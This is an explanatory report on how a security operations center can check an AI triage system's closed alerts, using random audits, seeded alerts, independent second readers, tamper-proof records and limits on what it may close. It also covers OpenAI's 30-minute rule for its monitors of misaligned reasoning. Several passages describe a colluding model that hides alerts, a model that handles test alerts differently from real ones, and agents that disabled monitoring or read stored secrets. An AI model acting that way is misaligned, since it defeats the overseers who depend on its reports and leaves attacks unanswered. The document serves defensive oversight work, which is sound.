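Suppose a security operations center (SOC) has 10,000 closed alerts, five of them wrongly closed, and four of those five are among the 1,000 high-stakes alerts. Reading about 530 randomly chosen high-stakes alerts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongly closed alert, compared with about 4,500 if the SOC sampled from all 10,000. This reduction depends on knowing which alerts could involve the most damage. A SOC that reads only high-stakes alerts learns nothing about the other 9,000, so it makes sense to read a small random sample of those too.

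A weighted sample can still be used to estimate the number of wrong closures in the whole queue if each alert counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If the sample includes 150 of the 1,000 high-stakes alerts and 50 of the 9,000 others, each sampled high-stakes alert represents about seven alerts and each of the others represents 180. One wrong closure among the 50 would suggest about 180 in that group, although an estimate from one case is very rough.

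Auditors can also use the way alerts were closed to choose which ones to check. In the ALERT-BENCH test by Tsegai and colleagues, 18.4% of closures after empty searches were wrong, compared with about 9% of all other closures. Auditors who read only closures after empty searches would have found about 1.7 times as many mistakes per alert as in a random sample, but they would have missed all 391 wrong closures that followed a search with results, almost two-thirds of the total.

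### Seeded alerts

A SOC can measure the miss rate directly with seeded alerts because it knows the right answer in advance. If triage closes eight of 100 seeded attack alerts, its estimated miss rate for that kind of alert is 8%. Ndichu and colleagues consider a limit of 2% typical. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that limit, a SOC needs about 150 seeded alerts, and triage must escalate every one.

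Seeds can expose a narrow blind spot that overall figures hide. In the earlier example, the system passed on only 10% of the flags about tampering with oversight, but its overall pass rate fell by less than one percentage point. Ten seeded flags about tampering would make the fault obvious, since a normal system would pass on nine or ten of them and the faulty one would probably pass on one or two. But someone has to think of testing that category first, because a general set of 200 seeds would contain only two such flags if it copied the real mix.

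The result holds only if triage treats the test alerts like real ones. Seeds built from old, well-known attacks may be easier to recognise than a new intrusion, which would make the measured miss rate too low. A model that can tell test alerts from real ones might also handle them differently, whether or not this amounts to deception. Replaying recorded attacks through the ordinary sensors, as Kersten and colleagues did, makes the test more realistic and also checks the path alerts take to triage.

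Seeds also take analysts' time. If triage escalates all 150 and analysts don't know they are tests, investigating them takes about 112 hours. The SOC can avoid this by removing each seed once triage has closed or escalated it, but then it learns nothing about how analysts would have handled the seeds. Frequent tests could also make staff too ready to assume that a strange alert is only a test.

OpenAI has announced similar measures since the Hugging Face incident. It is adding tripwires (decoys that should raise an alert when an intruder touches them) and automated probers, which regularly test whether its controls work. A prober's test would serve as a seeded alert if OpenAI tracked whether the resulting warning reached a person, but the company doesn't say if it does this.

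### A second, independent reader

A second reader can judge the same alert without seeing the first verdict, and this can help even when both readers are built on the same model. The five original designs in ALERT-BENCH all used GPT-4.1, but they disagreed about 310 of the 1,247 alerts. Of those 310, 167 (54%) were attack alerts, compared with 18% of the whole sample, so disagreement was a much better reason to call a person than the alert itself.

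If Direct-Prompt, the best of these designs, had made the decisions and the other four had served only as checks, they would have caught 65 of the 91 attack alerts it closed, but they would also have sent analysts another 142 harmless alerts. All five designs missed the remaining 26 attacks. Models from the same family can miss the same attacks, so models from a different family, or a person who decides before seeing the AI's verdict, might catch some of those 26.

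The second reader also needs its own access to the logs. If both readers use a log store that has lost part of its data, both may conclude that nothing happened. The second reader must start in a new conversation, because the designs that reviewed their own verdicts in the same conversation introduced more mistakes than they corrected.

### Records of closures, and news from outside

A SOC can make later checks easier by storing the evidence behind each closure where the triage system cannot change it, as in AIDA's add-only ledger. A useful record would include the exact searches and whether each one failed or found nothing, the version of the model and its instructions, and any exception that applied. If the SOC later discovers a bad prompt or a missing log source, it can find and reopen only the closures that depended on it.

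People don't find a wrongly closed alert in the record until they have a reason to look. That reason often comes from outside the organization, as it did at Target.

When a SOC learns of an incident from outsiders, it should search for earlier alerts about it. If there were none, the detector failed. If triage closed one, the SOC has found a wrong closure and can look for others like it. The SOC can also use these cases to make a rough estimate of triage's recall. If outsiders report 20 incidents for which alerts existed, and triage had already escalated 17 of them, the estimate is 85%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The estimate also covers only incidents that outsiders can notice, so successful espionage would hardly count.

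### What each check would catch

The checks differ in how well they deal with ordinary faults, interference by outsiders, and a model that hides alerts on purpose.

| Check | Faults | Outside interference | Colluding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Good if the fault affects many alerts | Good if it continues for long; poor for a single alert | Poor if the model hides alerts rarely |
| Seeded alerts | Good, including for alerts lost on the way | Good if the seeds cover the affected kind of alert | Good only if the model treats seeds as real |
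| Second reader | Good unless both rely on the same broken data | Good if only one reader is affected | Good if the second reader does not collude too |
| Permanent record | Identifies other closures with the same cause | Reveals changed instructions if intruders cannot edit it | Allows comparison of similar closures; the stated reasons may be false |
| Outside reports | Any fault, once the harm is visible | The same | The same |

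A colluding model is the hardest case because it could change its behavior in response to the check. Outside reports don't depend on the model's cooperation, but they arrive only after the damage. A random audit by people doesn't depend on it either and can come earlier, but it takes many hours of reading.

### Limits on what a system may close

A SOC can also restrict which alerts the system may close. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published guidance on AI in cyber defence in May. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* lists the British, Canadian and New Zealand centres as co-authors. The guidance recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or change a system's state. It would let AI act alone only where the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible.

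Closing an alert may not pass this test. Anyone can reopen the alert, but someone first has to learn that it needs reopening, and the attack continues in the meantime. The guidance does not address this problem directly. Its example of AI triage in a SOC presents suppressing false positives as a benefit and includes no check on what the system suppressed. Elsewhere, the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to test AI tools on their own systems, keep monitoring them, and ask vendors how they prevent automation bias.

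Three kinds of limit would apply these principles to closing:

- **Alerts that only people may close.** These could include alerts about administrator accounts, backups and the most valuable servers. The class has to be small. At NCSA, reserving just 1% of the 13,800 daily alerts would create about 103 hours of work a day, more than nine people can do in a shift. For a SOC with 100 alerts a day, even 5% would take less than four hours.
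- **A separate route for alerts about the monitoring system.** A changed triage prompt, a missing log source or an agent that switches off its monitor should go straight to named people, through software that the triage model does not control. Microsoft's preview agent goes the other way and triages alerts about possible log tampering.
- **A burden of proof on closing.** The system has to find evidence of a harmless explanation, or complete a thorough search, before it may close an alert. AIDA works this way.

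Requiring evidence to close an alert also helps when a triage agent loses access to part of the logs. When its searches come back empty, the system will escalate more alerts instead of closing them, and analysts will complain about the increase.

AIDA makes more work for analysts. It sent them 18.4% of the alerts in its test, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five original designs. Most of the extra alerts were attacks that the other designs had closed, but a SOC with fewer attacks would mainly get extra false alarms. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed would accept this, and thought language models should lean towards false positives.

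### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI put the burden of proof on the staff who review alerts from its monitors for misaligned reasoning. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

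The rule changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. If it had applied to the security tool's alerts before the summer's incidents, staff would have had to show that the alert on 27 June was false before letting the test continue. On 19 July, they would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

The rule covers only alerts severe enough to page someone, and neither of the October episodes in which agents disabled monitoring received the rating that triggers an immediate page. The rule also relies on people to carry out the pause. OpenAI was still building a system to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

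Extending the rule to less severe alerts would take a lot of investigation time. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents produced roughly 46 moderate alerts a week, which would take about 23 hours to investigate at half an hour each. Anthropic's monitor raised 10,000 flags a week in early 2026, which would take 5,000 hours. A thorough investigation in a SOC takes longer than 30 minutes, so a SOC following the rule would pause a lot of harmless activity, possibly including a hospital's records system or a bank's payments.

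A SOC could choose a milder default, such as locking the account involved. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that a mistaken lock was "not a big deal" because an administrator could undo it the next day. Another analyst thought such automated responses were too risky.

### The price of checking, and the unread queue

The table uses 45 minutes per investigation and the examples above.

| Check | Analyst time | Delay | False alarms |
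|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 200 closures | 150 hours | Days to months before a wrong closure turns up | None added |
| 150 seeded alerts | Up to 112 hours, plus the time to build them | Little, if tests run regularly | Up to 150, all intentional |
| Four extra AI readers for 1,247 alerts | About 107 hours on harmless alerts | Usually short | 142 |
| Permanent record | Little until someone needs it | None | None |
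| Outside reports | One investigation per report | Often weeks or months | Mistaken reports |
| Classes that only people may close | 45 minutes per alert | Time in the queue | Every harmless alert in the class |
| 30-minute rule | Up to half an hour per page, plus restarting the work | Harmless work stops if staff cannot clear it in time | Each unresolved false flag causes a pause |

The main objection to spending time on checking closed alerts is that attacks also go unnoticed in queues nobody reads. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep up with their alerts.

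*As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports on a newer survey for Prophet Security. The 250 respondents left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. 40% had switched off detection rules, or considered it, because they lacked the staff to deal with the alerts. Prophet sells AI triage and benefits from these findings, but it is still true that rereading closed alerts takes time away from open ones.

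Suppose a SOC receives 100 alerts a day and can investigate 40. If analysts picked 40 at random, they would reach about 40% of the real ones, and sorting by severity would probably improve on that. If a triage model with a 10% miss rate escalated 35 alerts a day, analysts would reach 90% of the real ones and have time to audit five of the alerts it closed.

Those five audits would cover 150 of the 1,950 alerts closed in a 30-day month. If two of the 1,950 were real, the SOC would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one that month. If two real alerts were closed every month, the chance of finding at least one within a year would be about 85%. The audits would take only a small part of the time the model has already saved.

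The comparison favours AI triage only if its miss rate is near 10%. With Chain-of-Verification's 70% miss rate, the SOC would do worse than by picking alerts at random. Managers can see how long an unread queue is and use that to ask for more staff. Wrongly closed alerts count as finished work, so a SOC that skips the checks may appear to have cleared its backlog.
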